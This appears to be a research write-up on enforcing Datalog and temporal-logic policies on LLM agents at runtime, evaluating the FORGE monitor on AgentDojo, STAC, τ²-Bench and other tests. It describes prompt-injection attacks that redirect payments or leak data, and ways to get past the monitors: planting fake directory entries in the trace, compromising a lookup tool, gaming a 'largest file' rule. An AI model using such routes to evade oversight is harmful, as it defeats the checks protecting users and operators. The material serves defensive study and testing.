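A rule can come with correct proofs and still miss most violations, or block half of an agent's legitimate work. Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive, look for these faults:

1. Replay recorded traces through the checker and compare its verdicts with the labels on the runs.
2. Seed known violations by editing a trace so that it breaks the rule in one particular way, and see whether the rule fires.
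3. Run the rules on harmless traces and count the false alarms.
4. Switch enforcement on for a live agent and compare how many tasks it completes with and without it.

The first three don't require running an agent, so a team can repeat them whenever someone edits a rule. The fourth is necessary because recordings can't show whether an agent will respond to a refusal by finding a permitted route, giving up or trying something worse.

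Seeded violations are most useful alongside harmless variants of the same trace. For the payroll rule with its approval condition, a small set could look like this:

| Change to the payroll run | Is the email a violation? | Mistake the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves the email | Yes | The rule never fires |
| A yes arrives at event 7 | No | The rule doesn't recognise approvals |
| The yes arrives after the email | Yes | The rule lacks a `Before` condition |
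| The email goes to Dana | No | The address test is wrong |
| The outside address comes second in a list | Yes | The rule tests only the first recipient |
| A separate agent reads the payroll file and shares nothing | No | The rule uses order instead of dependencies |

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more runs. If a rule raises no alarms on 30 harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless runs with no alarms.

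### What FORGE guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues first released FORGE in February 2026 under the name PCAS. The October version of their paper adds the AgentDojo tests and a much larger customer-service test, and the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise. The monitor works in a loop:

1. The system delivers the next waiting message to an agent.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The monitor evaluates the policy on the action and the events that may have led to it.
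4. If the policy refuses, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason as a new message, and the loop starts again.
5. If the policy allows the action, it runs. The recorder adds it to the event graph, and any result joins the waiting messages.

A `Deny` overrides any `Allow`, and the February version also refused any action without a matching `Allow`.

The loop guarantees that every action satisfies the policy when it runs, because an action can run only in step 5, after the check in step 3. This guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through the loop, and faithful observation, meaning that the recorded facts match what happened. A tool that opens its own network connection violates complete mediation, and an unrecorded dependency violates faithful observation. A team can test mediation by having a harmless tool attempt the same action through a shell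 command, a script and a web request, then checking that the monitor received all three.

The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's final answer, which is text, not an action. It also doesn't establish that the policy is the one the company wanted.

### Whether FORGE was first

FORGE's claim to be the first use of Datalog for the runtime security of agents depends on what counts as Datalog. Invariant Labs' language checked agent traces with Datalog-style rules in 2024, before FORGE. The claim is more plausible for strict Datalog, which includes recursion. The Datalog translation in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* came four months after FORGE.

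Palumbo and colleagues conclude with a narrower claim, that FORGE is the first framework to combine expressive declarative policies, causal tracking and deterministic enforcement for multi-agent systems. Maris, a 2025 system, already came close to this combination. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, it expresses privacy policies in the temporal logic MFOTL and checks them with the monitor MonPoly while the agents run. Causal tracking is therefore probably the new part of FORGE.

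### Replaying attacks through a temporal monitor

The same October 2026 study carried out the first three tests on a large scale by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, without running any agent. Its researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, and operating a device or changing its settings. They assigned each tool to a kind by matching its name against a list of keywords.

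| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |
| 483 STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| 301 unsafe records from R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records | 23.6% |
| 270 safe records from R-Judge | 16.3% |

The detection rate is lowest on R-Judge because many of its unsafe cases consist of harmful text, such as bad advice, which leaves no pattern in the tool calls. On STAC, three other monitors, including DejaVu and the verified monitor VeriMon, flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly. This agreement rules out most bugs in the monitors, but all four read the same converted log, so an error in the conversion would affect them all.

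The general rules raise too many false alarms to be used for automatic blocking. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, these rates would produce about 400 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers therefore recommend using the rules to choose runs for a person to review. Results also vary by domain. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's normal work there includes paying people.

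Although the rules refer to past events, on AgentDojo they reduce to checks on a single call. The user in AgentDojo writes only one message, at the start, and has no later chance to approve anything, so the recorded runs contain no approvals. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and a keyword filter on the proposed call would give the same verdicts. STAC has conversations with several turns, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

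τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, contains ordinary agent runs and no attacks. Its users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. A useful benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. The researchers also list twelve fields that each event should carry, including a timestamp, an approval identifier and the source of the data. None of the three attack datasets records timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

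These results therefore can't show whether a checker needs history, but a second experiment is more informative. Two banking runs can contain the same three calls, which read the inbox, list past transactions and send money. The payment goes to a supplier in the transaction list in one run and to an account number from an injected email in the other. The last call looks equally ordinary in both, so the researchers wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee is absent from earlier account data, and a similar rule for email recipients.

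| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message or shared file | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Using history roughly halved the false alarms for payments but lowered detection by nine percentage points. These figures are based on only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but recordings from other models showed the same pattern. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

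An attacker can also write into the history itself. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, the payee rule accepted 94.0% of the payments it had previously flagged. The figure for email recipients was 99.0%. They then changed the rule to trust a value only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made, which in the notation used here means joining `Output(o, c)` with a call `c` to the lookup tool. None of the planted lines got past the new rule. The old and new rules gave identical results on the original runs, so the difference appeared only when the test included an attacker who writes into the trace.

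An attacker who compromised the lookup tool could still get past the rules. The payee rule's trusted list also includes people who have sent money to the account, so an attacker could perhaps join it by sending the victim a cent.

### AgentDojo with enforcement on

FORGE's policy for AgentDojo checks where a call's arguments came from. Once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the agent may send data or money only to destinations found in a trusted source, such as the user's request or the operator's records. The user must also have asked for the kind of action the agent takes, such as a deletion, and in most cases for that particular target.

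Some requests describe the target without naming it. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around a rule that accepted a file if it was the largest in any listing in the conversation. After deleting the largest file, an agent could request a new listing and delete the next largest. An attacker's chosen file would also count as the largest if a search returned only that file. They added a rule that blocks the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing.

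They compared this policy with one from FIDES, an earlier information-flow system. The FIDES policy blocks every consequential call once the conversation contains untrusted content. They ran every task five times in each setting, with GPT-4o as the agent. In all the settings in the table, the model also received the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs.

| Policy | Attacks counted as successful | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
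|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Information flow (FIDES) | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's policy stops nearly all the attacks, but the agent completes about a quarter fewer tasks than it would without the policy. It still completes almost twice as many as under the information-flow policy, at a similar level of security. Refusals account for most of the loss. FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151.

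Much of the security gain came from measures that do not use the execution history. Repeating the user's request reduced attack success from 25.2% to 14.1%. Adding a filter that uses a language model to choose the permitted tools from the user's request reduced it to 3.1%. AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that event graphs help stop attacks, though tracking the origin of each argument clearly preserved more legitimate work than labelling the whole conversation.

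Of the 43 attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful against FORGE, 33 consisted of calls that FORGE had blocked. In the other 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which the monitor doesn't check. Without the repeated request, three hotel bookings also got through because the policy couldn't evaluate the user's conditions on price and rating.

The test used one fixed style of attack and a model from August 2024. More persuasive wording wouldn't change a rule that compares account numbers, but an attacker who knew the policy could target its gaps. A newer model might find permitted routes more often after a refusal, so the rules would prevent fewer tasks from being completed. It might also find routes that the rules don't cover. The 4,745 attacked runs cover only 949 combinations of task and attack, each repeated five times.

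### Customer service, drug safety and a small injection test

The customer-service test on τ²-Bench has no attacker. It covered all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks, with four trials per task for each model, or 1,968 trials with FORGE and the same number without. The agents had the company's written policy in their prompts in both conditions. Combining the paper's results for tasks with and without refusals gives these success rates:

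| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Enforcement can raise success here because breaking the airline's policy usually means failing the task. FORGE refused 93 calls in the airline trials, most often for an ineligible cancellation (42) or for luggage that nobody had requested (22). The agent still succeeded in 52 of the 68 trials with a refusal.

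The paper also splits the airline results by whether FORGE ever refused a call for a given task and model. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in the pairs with a refusal and stayed at 84.8% in the rest. This is good evidence that the refusals caused the gain, although only 33 task-model pairs had a refusal.

The February version reported a much larger improvement, from 48% to 93%. In that version, Palumbo and colleagues used only six tasks, chosen to provoke violations, and removed the written policy from the prompts of the agents that FORGE monitored. The October figures are a better guide to what a company would gain on its ordinary work.

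In the drug-safety system MALADE, agents without enforcement made 40 unauthorised queries for drug labels in 15 trials. With enforcement, FORGE blocked all 40 that they attempted. Agents reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials under each condition. The February version reported 42 violations, and 14 correct conclusions without enforcement. The trials show that agents can recover when these queries are refused, but they cover only three medical questions, too few to show how often enforcement would harm such research.

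The smallest test used GPT-4.1-mini and one injected text, which claimed that executives had authorised the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. A prompt forbidding such leaks failed in all five trials. Two versions of the clearance policy and the toxic-flow policy each stopped all five attacks, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time. Five trials are enough to show that the prompt was unreliable, but no leaks in five trials is statistically compatible with a leak rate of up to 45%. The rules should still block this attack if it is repeated, because they don't depend on how the model interprets the text.

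### When the rule is wrong

A deterministic checker enforces a mistaken rule every time, and the mistake may be in a label. In the MFOTL study, the keyword "ack" was meant to recognise acknowledgements but also matched `invite_user_to_slack` and similar tools. The checker counted 595 such calls as approvals, and each one suppressed every later rule in its run. After the researchers corrected this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

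FORGE's published rules have had errors too. The February airline rules refused any cancellation if the customer's reason was "accidental booking". The airline's policy lets such a customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, and the October rules allow this. The February rule still had a perfect score in its tests, because the agent was supposed to refuse in every cancellation task.

Missing rules are harder to notice. The airline and the shop both require agents to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policies omit this rule. In airline turns with tool calls, agents made several calls at once 34.5% of the time without FORGE and 34.0% with it. FORGE's guarantee still held, because it covers only the Datalog rules. Another airline rule is too loose because it accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one for a different reservation.

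Task scores miss most of these problems. When Palumbo and colleagues audited the retail runs without enforcement, they found 17 trials in which the agent looked up products before the customer logged in. The benchmark gave 13 of them full marks because it mainly checks the final state of the database.

Automatically translating a written policy adds further errors. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn an airline's policy into Python checks that run before each tool call. GPT-4o first matched passages of the policy to tools, finding 77% of the relevant passages. GPT-4.1 then wrote checks that passed 75% of the researchers' tests on average, or 82% when people had done the matching. The checks still raised task success from 45.0% to 68.5%. But in all 22 tasks the customer asked for something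 the policy forbids, so they are a poor test of whether the checks also block actions the policy allows.

Palumbo and colleagues set two requirements for a translation. Coverage means that every requirement in the written policy has a rule, and faithfulness means that every rule says what its requirement says. Their procedure checks both:

1. A language model splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes Datalog rules for each. The program checks that no requirement lacks a rule and no rule lacks a requirement.
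2. A model that sees only the rules describes them in plain English, and the procedure compares its descriptions with the original requirements.
3. The procedure checks the rules' assumptions about tool names, message roles and result fields against recorded runs.
4. A language model judges each recorded decision from the written policy. The procedure revises the rules until they agree with the judge or somebody finds that the judge was wrong.

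They translated the airline policy five times, using runs of ten tasks, and tested each version on three other tasks. All five versions agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. On the new tasks, two versions matched the hand-written policy's perfect score, while the worst completed 67% of trials. Seven of the eight failures were refusals of the same legitimate cancellation. The main error looks like this in simplified form:

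```
// Intended: any one of these is enough
MayCancel(r) :- BusinessCabin(r).
MayCancel(r) :- BookedWithin24Hours(r).
MayCancel(r) :- AirlineCancelled(r).
MayCancel(r) :- Insured(r), CoveredReason(r).

// Added by mistake: a reason is always required
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not CoveredReason(r).
```

A covered reason, such as illness, matters only when the customer relies on insurance, but the faulty rule required one from every customer. Palumbo and colleagues concede that agreement on recorded decisions doesn't show that a rule is right in other cases. They also concede that the translator and the judge use the same model, so both may misread a sentence in the same way. The recordings used for translation contained three attempted cancellations, all violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would have agreed with the judge on all three, and one permitted cancellation among the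 recordings would have shown that this rule was wrong.
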